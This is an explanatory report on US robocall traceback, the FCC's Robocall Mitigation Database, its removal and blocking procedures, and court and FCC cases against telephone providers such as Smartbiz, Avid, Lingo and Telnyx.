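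The FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026) set a deadline of May 1, 2026 for the 2025 data. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises observations on that year that the ITG gave FCC staff separately, mostly about who signed the calls. The originating provider had signed the call in 65 percent of tracebacks, so the signature directly identified the company that the ITG was looking for. The figure in the 2024 letter was 55 percent, although the two may not use the same base.

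### Ways to defeat a trace

One way to evade tracing is to pose as another provider. An impostor registers a web domain that resembles a real company's, or uses stolen company details in an FCC filing, then signs up with an American carrier as a wholesale customer. When the ITG asks where a call came from, the carrier names the real company, which never handled the call. By then the impostor has usually gone. Bercu describes networks of shell companies that send traffic, vanish when detected and return under new names. The ITG found impostors especially often behind calls from people who claimed to represent government agencies, utilities and banks.

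Robocallers also break into the accounts of legitimate businesses and call from there. The trace then leads to the hacked business, which may not have known that anyone else was using its phone system. The 7 percent figure counts hacking reports that providers made to the ITG. Many of these reports are probably true, but a provider could also claim that a customer was hacked in order to keep that customer's business. Hacking also makes the signatures less reliable. In 2025, about 75 tracebacks involved a spoofed number with an A-level attestation, and about 45 of those calls came from hacked calling platforms.

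Signatures can also identify the wrong company. In 2024 the ITG traced 336 calls with an A attestation signed by a company other than the originating provider. In 2025, about 1,000 tracebacks involved an A or B attestation from a provider further downstream. Many small providers left signing to a wholesale carrier until the FCC's rule of September 2025, so most of these cases were probably not attempts to hide the call's origin.

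The ITG also found nine companies that had signed calls with an A-level attestation although no provider in the chain had named them as a participant. This could be innocent if the signer was a cloud service that signs calls without carrying them. Otherwise, either somebody in the chain gave a false answer or one company was using another's credentials. In 2025, a few providers signed calls with certificates that had already been revoked.

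### Can carriers investigate carriers?

Smaller companies questioned the ITG's independence before the FCC had chosen a group to run tracebacks. In 2020 the Cloud Communications Alliance complained that only the largest providers sat on the ITG's Executive Committee, and that a seat required a financial contribution. INCOMPAS asked for an independent board and a clearer account of the fees. The FCC rejected both requests. It said that six of the committee's 13 members did not belong to USTelecom, that nobody had shown any harm, and that the companies paying for the work could reasonably set its policies. Any provider could join the ITG itself without paying.

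This answers the charge that USTelecom favours its own members, but not the broader worry that carriers as a group may be lenient with themselves, since all 13 members were carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile.

Two companies have tried to replace the ITG. ZipDX applied in 2022 but withdrew after agreeing to supply the group with robocall surveillance data, according to the law firm site tlp.law. A year later iconectiv, which vets the companies that want to sign calls, applied and proposed that a board of industry, government and other stakeholders govern tracebacks. USTelecom objected that iconectiv had not said who would sit on the board or how it would fund the work. It also pointed out that iconectiv's majority owner, Ericsson, had bought the large VoIP provider Vonage. In the FCC's *Implementing Section 13(d) of the Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement*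 (2023), the Enforcement Bureau kept the ITG, mainly because iconectiv's application was too vague to assess. ZipDX supported that outcome but complained of "the financial secrecy that surrounds the traceback operation".

The ITG defends itself by saying that its process is neutral and that carriers from every part of the industry take part. By 2023 it could say that most of its Executive Committee came from outside USTelecom. Twelve providers told the FCC that so many companies would probably not cooperate with a biased body. That argument is reasonable for the years when cooperation was voluntary, but it is weaker now that providers must answer traceback requests.

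No rival applied to become the registered consortium in 2024, and Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance* (2025) reports that none applied in 2025. The FCC again invited applications in *Enforcement Bureau Requests Letters of Intent to Become the Registered Industry Consortium* (2026) and promised a decision by August 24, 2026 if anyone applied. A newcomer has to show that it can run tracebacks competently, which is difficult for a company that has never been allowed to run them officially.

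### The missing quarterly reports

Critics also object to how little the public can see of tracebacks. In February 2022 Senators John Thune and Edward Markey asked the FCC to be more open about them. Seven quarterly reports followed, naming the providers that traces led to and those that didn't respond. The reports stopped after 2024.

In Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, Priezkalns suspects that the reports ended because the industry wanted to avoid scrutiny. They had shown a long rise in illegal calls traced to the big mobile networks, which have political and financial ties to USTelecom. Tom Walker, who led fraud investigations for AT&T and T-Mobile for 20 years, told the FCC in a filing that it ended the reports because they showed how often it failed to act. Both explanations are plausible, but neither critic has direct evidence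 of the motive.

When Priezkalns confronted Bercu at an industry meeting in London in December 2024, Bercu replied that nobody was obliged to produce the reports. He was right about the law. The TRACED Act requires one report a year, and a letter from two senators doesn't create a legal duty, but the lack of a duty isn't a reason to stop producing the reports.

The yearly report still lists providers and their responses. The 2024 data is also available as a spreadsheet, so Priezkalns goes too far in calling the 88-page document useless because of its formatting. The delay is a better complaint. The FCC published the list on December 23, 2025, so a provider that ignored requests in January 2024 did not appear in it for almost two years. A carrier deciding whether to accept that provider's traffic needed the information much sooner.

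Walker's filing shows that outsiders can use regular data to identify unresponsive providers. He found 49 providers that each received more than five requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and ignored at least 85 percent of them. The FCC took an average of two years to remove 31 of them from its database, and the other 18 were still in good standing when he wrote. These figures reflect worse on the FCC than on the ITG, because the ITG had recorded the missing answers.

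Publishing names carries risks. A company may turn up in a trace because a criminal hacked its customer or stole its identity, and it might sue if named. Bercu has asked Congress to protect the consortium from nuisance lawsuits and to designate it for five years at a time instead of one. A bill that Markey and Thune introduced in 2021 would give it immunity for "receiving, sharing, or publishing" information about suspected illegal calls, according to Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021). The bill would also let either the FCC or the consortium publish the names of uncooperative providers, according to TransNexus' *Legislation introduced to enhance robocall traceback*.

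The Senate has since passed that measure as part of a larger bill, the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, according to *Senate Passes Markey Amendments to Crack Down on Illegal Robocalls* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A House subcommittee approved the larger bill on September 1, 2026, the Thai news site RYT9 reported. The Senate version would also require a study of whether to release traceback results periodically. Immunity would make it safer for the ITG to publish names, but the bill would not require it to. Immunity would also make it harder for companies that thought the ITG had treated them unfairly to challenge it in court.

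## 2021 to 2026: registration, vetting duties and orders to block

A completed traceback gives the FCC the name of the provider that put a suspect call on the network. To keep that provider from carrying more illegal calls, the agency relies mainly on the Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD), a public register that opened on April 20, 2021. Other providers may accept a provider's calls only if it is listed, so the FCC can cut it off by deleting its entry. Deletion works even if the provider can't pay a fine or the Justice Department doesn't collect one.

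### What a provider files

The database began as a way to check progress on call signing. Originating and terminating providers had to state whether they had adopted STIR/SHAKEN fully, partly or not at all, and only those that had not fully adopted it needed a plan for keeping illegal robocalls off their networks. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a notice proposing new rules, the FCC extended the duty to gateway providers in May 2022 and to the remaining intermediate providers, such as the two in the middle of the Ohio telemarketer's call, in March 2023. Since February 26, 2024, every provider has needed a plan, even if it signs all its calls. By July 2026 the database held more than 11,000 filings.

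In its advisory *Mobile Virtual Network Operators (MVNOs) Must File Certifications and Robocall Mitigation Plans* (2026), the FCC reminded companies that sell mobile service over another carrier's network that they too must register and answer traceback requests.

The FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026), an order removing 14 companies, lists what a filing must contain:

- the company's name and address, its principals, parent companies and affiliates, and a person to contact about robocalls
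- its role in carrying calls, how far it has adopted STIR/SHAKEN, and the basis for any exemption it claims
- a mitigation plan, which describes how it vets customers and upstream providers and what software it uses to spot suspicious traffic
- whether it or an affiliate has faced official action or investigation in the past two years over illegal robocalls or a defective filing
- a promise to answer every traceback request within 24 hours

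An officer of the company must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. According to the FCC's *Initial Determination Order and Order to Show Cause* (2026), a mitigation programme is sufficient if it includes detailed practices that should significantly reduce illegal robocalls, and the provider must then follow those practices. Because the FCC can hold a company to each promise, a cautious company has a reason to promise as little as it can.

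Two additions in 2026 should make filings more accurate. Providers now have to recertify their filings by March 1 each year, according to the law firm Lerman Senter's notice *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*. Since February 5, 2026, the base fine has been $10,000 for submitting false or inaccurate information and $1,000 for failing to update a filing within ten business days of a change. These fines accumulate daily until the provider corrects the problem, up to a legal maximum.

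### How the register controls access

Suppose the Ohio telemarketer's originating provider is missing from the database. The first intermediate provider must refuse all its calls, legal or illegal, and so must every other provider, so finding a new wholesale carrier would not help. The originating provider can still connect its own customers to each other, but few people would pay for a telephone service limited to those calls.

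The ban also affects foreign companies that the FCC would struggle to fine. A US gateway provider may not accept calls from an unlisted foreign provider if they display American numbers, so foreign carriers file as well.

Downstream providers have to check the register and refuse traffic from unlisted providers, even though they lose revenue by doing so. They face penalties if they don't. Mintz's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream* reports that the FCC proposed a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam for allegedly accepting suspicious foreign calls from Axfone, an unlisted provider.

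Getting listed has been much easier than the consequences of removal would suggest. One provider, Chase Tech, uploaded a medical journal article about hysterectomies as its robocall mitigation plan, according to former AT&T and T-Mobile investigator Tom Walker in the filing that Commsrisk quotes. The FCC removed Chase Tech on September 15, 2025, because the company had given the personal details of someone who had no connection to it, according to tlp.law's *FCC's Removes Chase Tech LLC from RMD* (2025). Walker says he had reported the identity theft ten months earlier, and that the removal order did not mention the article.

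This plan stayed in the database, probably because no one at the FCC had read it. Filings are public so that providers can look at each other's practices, and Chase Tech appeared in traceback reports, which means another company had probably accepted its calls. That company also had a duty to know who was sending it traffic, and a glance at the plan would have raised doubts.

### The duties to vet customers and suppliers

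Under the know-your-customer (KYC) rule, an originating provider must take "affirmative, effective measures" to prevent new and renewing customers from using its network for illegal calls, including knowing its customers and exercising due diligence. Under the know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule, every provider must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies sending it calls directly do not use its network to carry "a high volume of illegal traffic".

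An originating provider has to guard against any illegal calls from its customers, while a wholesale carrier only has to guard against a high volume from upstream providers. The rule does not define "high volume". The difference makes sense because an originating provider can question the telemarketer directly, whereas a wholesale carrier will pass on some illegal calls however careful it is.

A provider that made proper inquiries and was lied to would have a reasonable defence under the KYC rule, even though both rules require the provider's efforts to be "effective". On a literal reading, any measure that failed was not effective, but due diligence usually refers to the care a company takes rather than the result. The word "reasonable" in the KYUP rule supports a similar defence.

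Neither rule lists the documents a provider must collect or the questions it must ask. In December 2025 SK Teleco, a provider trying to avoid exclusion, told the FCC that it would improve its vetting by requiring a documented purpose for high-volume calling and looking harder at customers that sold "lead generation" or "order confirmation". The company would also set alerts for large numbers of short calls, and might ask for sample scripts before accepting riskier business. These checks are sensible, but the current rules don't specifically require any of them. In spring 2026 the FCC proposed requiring specific checks.

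The KYUP rule requires a provider to vet only the companies that send it calls directly. In the example, the mobile company must vet the second intermediate provider, which must vet the first, which must vet the originating provider. This keeps the work manageable because each company examines only businesses it has a contract with, but one careless company can let illegal traffic into the rest of the chain.

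Resellers complicate the distinction between a customer and an upstream provider. The KYC rule applies when a wholesale carrier sells service directly to a telemarketer, but if the carrier sells to a reseller that serves the telemarketer, it has only the looser KYUP duty, because the reseller is itself a provider. A telemarketer therefore has a reason to present itself as a telephone company. It would have to register in the database, but Chase Tech's filing showed that this was not much of an obstacle.

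### Two procedures for cutting off a provider

The FCC can exclude a provider because of a defective filing or because of illegal traffic. The procedures, as the FCC describes them, are as follows:

| | Removal from the database | Order to block |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | The filing is missing information or is false | The provider is carrying suspected illegal calls and does not deal with them adequately |
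| Opening notice | The FCC explains the defect and allows 14 days to correct it | The FCC identifies the calls and allows 14 days to investigate, block them and report back |
| Second warning | An order to show cause, with 14 days to correct the filing or defend it | An Initial Determination Order, with 14 days to respond |
| Last step | A removal order | A Final Determination Order, up to a year after the initial one |
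| When other providers must stop accepting calls | Within two business days | From 30 calendar days after the order |

If the FCC issued each order as soon as the provider's time to reply ran out, removal would take about a month and a blocking order would take effect in about two months.

A provider that receives a notice of suspected illegal traffic must block the identified calls and any substantially similar ones, unless its investigation finds that the calls were legal. It must also certify that the blocking will continue and explain how it will recognise similar calls in future. The FCC issues an initial order if the provider doesn't answer, answers inadequately, keeps sending similar traffic, or says the calls are legal and the FCC disagrees.

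Companies that take a provider's traffic can act sooner. They may block all of it if the provider has not effectively dealt with the illegal calls within 48 hours of the FCC's notice, but they must first send the FCC a brief explanation of why they think the provider failed.

In practice, the FCC can use the faster removal procedure for much more than missing paperwork. Every provider's filing includes a promise to answer traceback requests and a statement about call signing. If the provider then ignores a request or sends unsigned calls, the FCC can treat the filing as false, which is grounds for removal without proof that any particular call was illegal.

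### SK Teleco and Digital Solutions

SK Teleco's case went through both procedures at once. According to the FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026), the company originated 13 identified robocalls in January and February 2025. In the recordings, a caller claiming to be "Mary" or "Kimberly" from Walmart announced an order for a PlayStation 5 costing $919.45 and told people to press 1 to cancel it. People who pressed 1 or called back reported reaching live operators, some of whom pretended to be from a federal agency and tried to get Social Security numbers. SK Teleco did not dispute originating the calls. It also failed to answer 16 traceback requests between March 31 and April 11, 2025.

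The FCC sent its notice on December 2, 2025. SK Teleco replied the next day that it had blocked the responsible accounts in April. A week later it blamed a badly configured spam filter for the missed traceback requests, and said it had answered or was answering all 16. In March 2026 the ITG confirmed that it had still received no answers. The FCC issued its initial order on April 20, and the company signed for the letter but did not respond. On June 12 the agency removed SK Teleco from the database and ordered downstream providers to block its calls. Those providers had 30 days to comply with the blocking order but only two business days to comply with the removal, so the longer deadline made no practical difference.

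Digital Solutions, a Denver provider, did even less to defend itself. The FCC identified 51 prerecorded calls that the company had originated for three customers between May and July 2025, including 19 offering loans for which recipients had supposedly prequalified. The agency sent a notice on April 2, 2026. The company revised its mitigation plan the next day but did not answer the notice until May 5, almost three weeks late. In a short email, it said it had dropped the customers long ago and had received no complaints for more than nine months. It did not provide results from an investigation, give a plan for blocking similar calls, or explain why it had sent ten unsigned calls in August 2025 after certifying that it signed all its calls. The FCC issued an initial order on June 29 and later ordered other providers to block the company's traffic, according to *FCC Orders Providers to Block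 Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (Keith, 2026).

Both companies said that the illegal calls had ended months before the FCC wrote to them. If that was true, the threat of exclusion did not stop the calls, although earlier traceback requests may have prompted the companies to act. The cases reached a final order largely because the companies failed to answer properly. One lost its access after carrying 13 illegal calls and then ceasing to answer letters. A provider that carried many more could have kept its access by investigating and reporting on them fully. This is a reasonable way to treat companies that won't cooperate, but it is a weak penalty for having taken the customer in the first place.

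Belthrough's case is better evidence that the blocking procedure is needed. In September 2025, the FCC sent the company a notice about calls that impersonated internet providers and offered fake discounts or demanded payment in gift cards, according to Somos' *FCC's Latest Robocall Crackdown*. Belthrough did not respond meaningfully and kept transmitting suspected illegal calls, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). The FCC issued its final order in March 2026.

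### Who pays for a mistake

If the FCC wrongly removes a provider, the provider loses its business and its customers can no longer call people on other networks. A dentist who buys phone service from a small reseller, for example, has no part in the reseller's dispute with the FCC and may not know about it. After a removal order, other companies must stop accepting the reseller's calls within two business days, which gives the dentist very little time to switch providers. A blocking order takes effect after 30 days, which would help more, but the dentist doesn't get that time if the FCC also removes the reseller.

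The two warnings are the main protection against error, but they protect the dentist only indirectly because the FCC sends them to the provider. Neither procedure, as described in the FCC's orders, includes a notice to the provider's customers. A removed company needs permission from two FCC bureaus to file again, so correcting its form is not enough to return.

After a provider is removed, other providers must still carry its calls to 911, and must make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from 911 centres and government emergency numbers. Calls to doctors, pharmacies or relatives have no such protection. The FCC says its general blocking rules differ slightly, letting a provider block a 911 call if it knows without a doubt that the call is unlawful. That exception could matter, because Mintz reports that the agency has accused two providers, Aspireistic and CallsTo, of originating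 illegal robocalls to 911 centres.

In August 2025, the FCC removed 1,203 providers in one order, and many then asked to return. To limit disruption to consumers, the agency provisionally reinstated those that had asked and had at least tried to fix their filings. It later warned providers not to expect this again. Provisional reinstatement was sensible, but it showed that the FCC finds it difficult to carry out its threat of removal against many companies at once, at least when they have real customers.

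### Whom the FCC has removed

Apart from its 2022 order to block the car-warranty calls, the FCC started cautiously. Its first proceedings to remove providers from the Robocall Mitigation Database, also in 2022, involved seven providers, including Global UC and Sharon Telephone Company, according to *FCC Enforcement Bureau Orders 7 Providers to Show Cause*, a notice on the Cloud Communications Alliance's website. In February 2024 it removed 12 other providers for failing to correct obvious defects. They included My Taxi Ride and the Saudi mobile operator Mobily, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Enforcement Bureau Removes Carriers From Robocall Mitigation Database* (2024).

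The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected to this approach in *FCC Prohibits Call Traffic from Providers*, arguing that occasional action against a few companies with bad filings would do little about billions of illegal calls. It said the FCC should pursue providers that carried those calls or repeatedly ignored tracebacks.

The FCC has since removed many more companies, although most of them for defective filings:

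| Date | Providers cut off | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| August 6, 2025 | 185 | Missing or incomplete plans |
| August 25, 2025 | 1,203 | Missing or incomplete plans |
| September 15, 2025 | Chase Tech | False identity |
| September 30, 2025 | 13 | Deficient filings, in most cases apparently because of ignored tracebacks |
| March 2026 | Belthrough | Suspected illegal calls |
| June 12, 2026 | SK Teleco | Illegal calls and ignored tracebacks |
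| September 2, 2026 | 14 | Missing information |
| October 2026 | Digital Solutions | Suspected illegal calls and a false filing |
| October 2026 | Mexico IP Phone | Deception |
| November 13, 2026 | 8 | Ignored tracebacks |

*FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports the agency's total of more than 1,400 removals since January 2025. Two orders in August 2025 account for 1,388 of them, or about 13.7 percent of the filings in the database by the count in TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs*. Fewer companies are still cut off than the total suggests, because the FCC let some back in. For example, the 14 companies it removed in September 2026 had all been among the 1,203 removed a year earlier.

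The FCC had warned providers before the August removals. Providers had to update their filings by February 26, 2024, and the FCC wrote in March to those that had not. In December it ordered 2,411 providers to correct their filings or defend them. The FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2025), the order of August 25, removed about half of these companies because their plans were missing or incomplete. The order of August 6 gave the same reason for removing the first 185, but the FCC (2025) added in a press release that all 185 had apparently taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigators.

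When the FCC removes a company for a defective filing, it does not have to trace calls or argue about whether someone consented to them. A provider that ignores letters about its filing for more than a year is also unlikely to answer a traceback within 24 hours. But a missing plan doesn't show that a company carried illegal calls. Some of the removed companies may have been dormant, and the many requests for reinstatement show that others were working businesses that had neglected a form. The 1,400 removals are therefore a poor measure of how many robocallers lost their access.

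The orders about tracebacks come closer to what EPIC wanted, although the FCC also describes them as removals for deficient filings. According to Somos, on September 9, 2025, the FCC named 12 providers that had promised to answer traceback requests but had not done so. tlp.law's *FCC Removes Ananya Traders LLC and Other Companies from RMD* (2025) reports that the FCC removed 12 companies, apparently the same ones, and a thirteenth, Ananya Traders, three weeks later.

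The FCC banned Mexico IP Phone in October 2026 for using deceptive methods, according to *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations* (D'Attaray, 2026). The agency had earlier accused the company of trying to obtain telephone numbers with a forged FCC document.

The database may also become a tool for other policies. In December 2025 the FCC threatened to remove China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from it. Their filings lacked required information, but the agency also cited national security, for the first time in such a case, according to *FCC First National Security Cited for Removal from Robocall Mitigation Database*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Priezkalns complains in Commsrisk that the FCC singled out these companies while missing hundreds of other bad plans, and that the database lets it impose trade sanctions in the name of consumer protection. The first complaint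 is weak, since the agency had removed more than a thousand companies for similar defects four months earlier. The second is more serious, because a provider can fix its filing but can do little about a government's distrust of its home country.

### Why removal takes two years

The FCC appears to have been slow to act on the clearest warnings. Walker counted 49 providers that ignored most of their traceback requests, and the agency had removed 31 of them, after an average of two years. The other 18 were still listed, though that does not prove they were still sending calls. The FCC may have dropped some of the 31 in its mass removal of August 2025 because their plans were incomplete, not because they ignored tracebacks. If so, its response to the ignored tracebacks would look even weaker.

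The eight removals of November 13, 2026 provide a separate test of Walker's criticism, because the FCC's *Order* (2026) of August 27 lists the dates of the requests that each company failed to answer. Removal took between 16 and 33 months from the earliest listed request, and the average of just over two years is close to Walker's. The FCC's own records therefore support his criticism, and the agency had not become noticeably faster in these cases almost a year after he made it.

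The slowest case was Advantage Investors. The ITG sent it 12 requests between February 27 and March 5, 2024, and received no answers. State attorneys general acted in August 2025, when the Anti-Robocall Multistate Task Force issued its *Notice to Advantage Investors* (2025). The FCC first notified the company of the problem on September 29, 2025, 19 months after the ITG's requests. It issued its order 11 months later, on August 27, 2026, and removed the company from the database 11 weeks after that. Until the removal, the FCC's rules allowed other providers to accept the company's calls.

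The right to reply explains very little of this delay. Advantage Investors had two 14-day periods to respond, or four weeks out of more than two and a half years. A government shutdown that began just after the September 2025 notice may explain a few more weeks. The FCC's order relies on ITG reports from July 2025, so part of the delay may have come before the FCC's investigators had the case. But the ITG had named unresponsive providers in its quarterly reports until the end of 2024, and the FCC could have used those.

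The FCC has moved faster in other cases. In September 2025, it went from an order naming 12 companies to a removal order in three weeks. The facts in such cases are simple, since the ITG's portal records whether a provider has answered. The rules would already let the agency send a notice soon after a company misses several requests and remove it about a month later. Two years is a long time to leave such a provider connected, since a single company can send millions of calls in a day.

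## 2020 to 2026: fines and lawsuits against providers

Removing a provider from the database stops its future calls, but does not penalise it for calls it has already carried or compensate people who lost money to them. Fines and lawsuits can do both, but the regulator or plaintiff has to show that the provider was at fault. The outcome often depends on how much the provider knew, or tried to find out, about its customer's calls.

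### Knowing and failing to check

One group of laws penalises a provider that helped a caller it knew was breaking the law. The main example is the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which also covers a provider that consciously avoided knowing. A second group, written by the FCC, penalises a provider for not taking precautions, regardless of whether it knew about the illegal calls.

Conscious avoidance is more than carelessness. Suppose the Ohio telemarketer's originating provider receives a traceback notice about a recording that threatens people with arrest. The provider's call records would show thousands of very short calls from constantly changing numbers, but the owner decides not to look at them. A court could treat that owner as knowing about the scam. If no warning had arrived and the owner had never thought to check the records, the provider would probably be negligent at most. The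 FTC's rule does not cover negligence, but the FCC's vetting rule can.

| Law or rule | Who can enforce it | What makes a provider liable |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketing Sales Rule | Federal government, states, and individuals who each lost more than $50,000 | It gave a telemarketer substantial assistance while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, of violations |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 | FCC, states and individuals | It was highly involved in the calls, or had actual notice of illegal use and took no steps to prevent it |
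| Truth in Caller ID Act | Federal government and states | It knowingly caused a misleading number to appear, with intent to defraud or cause harm |
| FCC rule on knowing customers | FCC | It did not take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep customers from making illegal calls |
| FCC rule on the Robocall Mitigation Database | FCC | It accepted calls from a provider that was not listed |

The last two rules do not require proof that the provider knew about any illegal call. The FCC can fine a company only for a "willful" or repeated violation, but in communications law an act is willful if the company meant to do it, even if it did not mean to break a rule.

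The 1991 act applies to whoever makes a call and does not mention providers that carry other people's calls. To decide whether a provider is liable, courts have relied on a test that the FCC set out in 1992, when it compared telephone companies to carriers that transmit obscene material. An individual who wins under the act can collect $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful.

### Traceback notices as proof

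Investigators can prove what warnings a provider received, though they can rarely prove directly what its owners believed about a customer. A traceback notice is particularly useful evidence because it is dated and identifies a specific call, and the provider's reply shows that someone there read it.

Florida sued Smartbiz Telecom, an intermediate provider, in December 2022. According to the court's 2023 order (*Office of the Attorney General v. Smartbiz Telecom LLC*, on FindLaw), the state alleged that the Industry Traceback Group (ITG) had notified the company more than 250 times about fraudulent or otherwise illegal calls. Florida also alleged that Smartbiz kept carrying such calls, did not analyse its own call records, and accepted large volumes of short calls that displayed American numbers but came from a country with a different numbering format.

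Smartbiz replied that it only carried traffic, was not an originating provider and had no means of making calls, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Smartbiz, Florida AG Argue Traceback Claims in State's Robocall Suit* (2023). Communications Litigation Today's *Fla. AG* (2023) reports that Smartbiz also stressed the many layers of contracts between it and the callers. Florida answered that knowingly transmitting fraudulent calls is illegal wherever a company is in the call chain, and asked for $41.9 million.

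In August 2023 Judge Jose Martinez refused to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Martinez held that more than 250 tracebacks would give Smartbiz actual notice under the FCC's 1992 test, and that the company had allegedly done nothing to prevent further illegal calls. He cited two earlier private lawsuits in West Virginia, *Hurley v. Messer* (2018) and *Mey v. All Access Telecom* (2021), in which courts had let similar claims against providers go ahead.

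Smartbiz's other defences also failed. It argued that the companies upstream were equally responsible and that Florida had to sue them too, but Martinez held that a plaintiff need not sue every wrongdoer at once. It also argued that the TRACED Act overrode Florida's claims. Martinez rejected this partly because he mistook the act, which Congress passed, for an FCC regulation. His conclusion still looks right, because preemption means federal law overriding state law, and four of Florida's five claims were federal.

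Martinez's ruling on caller ID is less convincing. He found that Smartbiz had "knowingly caused" false numbers to appear, but he did not separately discuss its intent, which the Truth in Caller ID Act also requires. He relied on the case against Scott Rhodes, who had chosen the false numbers himself, but a company that passes on a caller's false number may know it is false without sharing the caller's purpose.

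On September 19, 2024, the court granted Florida summary judgment under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, finding the facts clear enough to hold Smartbiz liable without a trial. TCPAWorld's *CARRIER CARNAGE* (2024), a post on a site for telemarketing lawyers, called the ruling "nearly unthinkable" because Smartbiz had neither originated the calls nor sold service to the caller. The decision does not bind other courts, but it weakens the defence of merely carrying calls for any provider that has received repeated warnings, since Smartbiz was about as far from the telemarketer as a wholesale carrier usually is.

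No court in these cases has settled how many warnings are enough. A count alone would be unfair to large carriers, which receive more notices because they carry more calls. The provider's response to each notice is better evidence. If Smartbiz had cut off the source of every traced call, its record of 250 notices might have shown that it was responsive. The 1992 test allows for this, because it requires both actual notice and a failure to act.

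### XCast and Avid

The federal government sued XCast Labs, an internet telephone company, in May 2023 under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, accusing it of helping illegal telemarketing campaigns. XCast agreed to a court order in January 2024, before any court had ruled on what it knew about the campaigns. According to the Justice Department's *United States Settles Suit Against Telecommunications Service Provider*, the order requires the company to screen its customers and their calls. It also includes a $10 million penalty, which the court suspended because XCast could not pay.

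The Congressional Research Service estimates that the traffic in that case included billions of illegal robocalls. Even at one billion calls, the full penalty would have been one cent per call. The screening requirement may therefore matter more than the penalty. A company that violates a court order can face contempt proceedings, which are quicker than a new lawsuit.

The largest case is still undecided. In May 2023 the attorneys general of 48 states and the District of Columbia sued Avid Telecom, a small Arizona provider, along with its owner, Michael Lansky, and its vice president, Stacey Reeves. They accused the company of initiating and facilitating billions of illegal calls. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General Moody Takes Legal Action Against Avid Telecom* (2023) states that Avid had been put on notice more than 300 times. Naming the two executives makes it harder for them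 to escape a judgment by closing the company and opening another, as some robocallers have done.

Avid asked the court to dismiss the case, or to pause it so the FCC and FTC could consider the claims first. Judge Cindy Jorgenson refused both requests in May 2024, according to Communications Litigation Today's *Ariz. Judge Denies Robocalling Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss State AGs’ Complaint* (2024). She left open whether Avid is a common carrier, a question that would need more evidence, as Law360's *Arizona, State of et al v. Michael D Lansky LLC et al* reports. The FTC has no authority over common carriers when they act as common carriers, so if Avid qualifies, the states may lose their claims under the FTC's rule and have to rely on the other laws.

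The case was still going in July 2026, more than three years after the states filed it. Lawsuits that depend on proving what a provider knew are slow partly because the plaintiff has to collect the warnings, the call records and the provider's internal messages. Much of this work is unnecessary under the FCC's vetting rule.

### Lingo and the cloned president

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received robocalls in which an AI-generated copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. A political consultant had arranged the calls, which displayed someone else's number. Lingo Telecom, the originating provider, signed them with an A-level attestation.

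The FCC accused Lingo of giving the calls an A-level attestation without adequately checking the customer's right to use the number, and proposed a $2 million fine. It did not need to prove that Lingo knew the voice was fake. In August 2024 Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to a compliance plan that requires it to verify information from its customers and the companies that send it calls.

A false A-level attestation is fairly easy to prove, because an investigator can ask who the number belongs to. The settlement therefore gives providers a clear reason to check numbers before signing calls. It is weaker authority on how thoroughly they must investigate customers in general, because a settlement binds only the company that agreed to it.

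### Telnyx and the limits of a flexible rule

The FCC soon cited Lingo's settlement in a much more contested case involving Telnyx, a provider of internet telephone service. On February 6, 2024, someone using the name MarioCop opened two accounts with Telnyx. That night and the next morning, the accounts sent robocalls from a fictitious FCC "Fraud Prevention Team" to more than a dozen FCC employees and some of their relatives. Telnyx blocked both accounts within 17 hours of the first call and told the FCC what had happened. The agency never found out who had opened the accounts.

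A year later, the FCC proposed a fine of $4,492,500. *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls this the first such action under the customer-vetting rule. Devine, Bagg and Smith of the law firm HWG write that the notice means a provider cannot take a customer's information at face value, and that the notice points to the procedures in the Lingo settlement as a guide.

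Telnyx's lawyers, Martin, Daniels and colleagues (2025), responded that the company had no fair notice of such a duty. The rule requires effective measures, but the FCC had said it did not expect perfection. They argued that the agency was treating any successful fraud as proof of a violation, which amounted to strict liability. They also pointed out that the FCC's only precedent, a settlement with another company, came six months after the calls.

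Telnyx said it blocked about half of all attempted sign-ups, and that only about 0.2 percent of its customers were the subject of a traceback request. These self-reported figures don't prove that its checks on MarioCop were adequate, but they make Telnyx a very different defendant from Smartbiz or Avid, which allegedly kept carrying illegal traffic after hundreds of warnings.

The fair-notice argument gained some support in May 2026, when the FCC (2026) proposed new rules to fill what it called a "gap" between its current requirement and the rigorous checks that consumers need. It is hard to justify fining a company for skipping a check that the agency later proposes to make compulsory. But even a flexible rule has a minimum, and if Telnyx accepted details that a brief look would have shown to be false, the FCC could fairly say the company had not exercised due diligence. The agency's case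 would then rest on Telnyx's checks, and not only on the fact that a scammer got through.

The law firm Roth Jackson disputes the size of the fine, objecting that the FCC charged $2,500 for each of roughly 1,800 calls when Telnyx had made at most one or two vetting mistakes. But a fine for each call gives a provider a strong reason to stop the calls quickly. If MarioCop had kept calling at the same rate for a week, the fine under the same formula would have been about $44 million. A fixed fine for each badly vetted customer would be the same whether the provider stopped the calls in 17 hours or let them run for a month.

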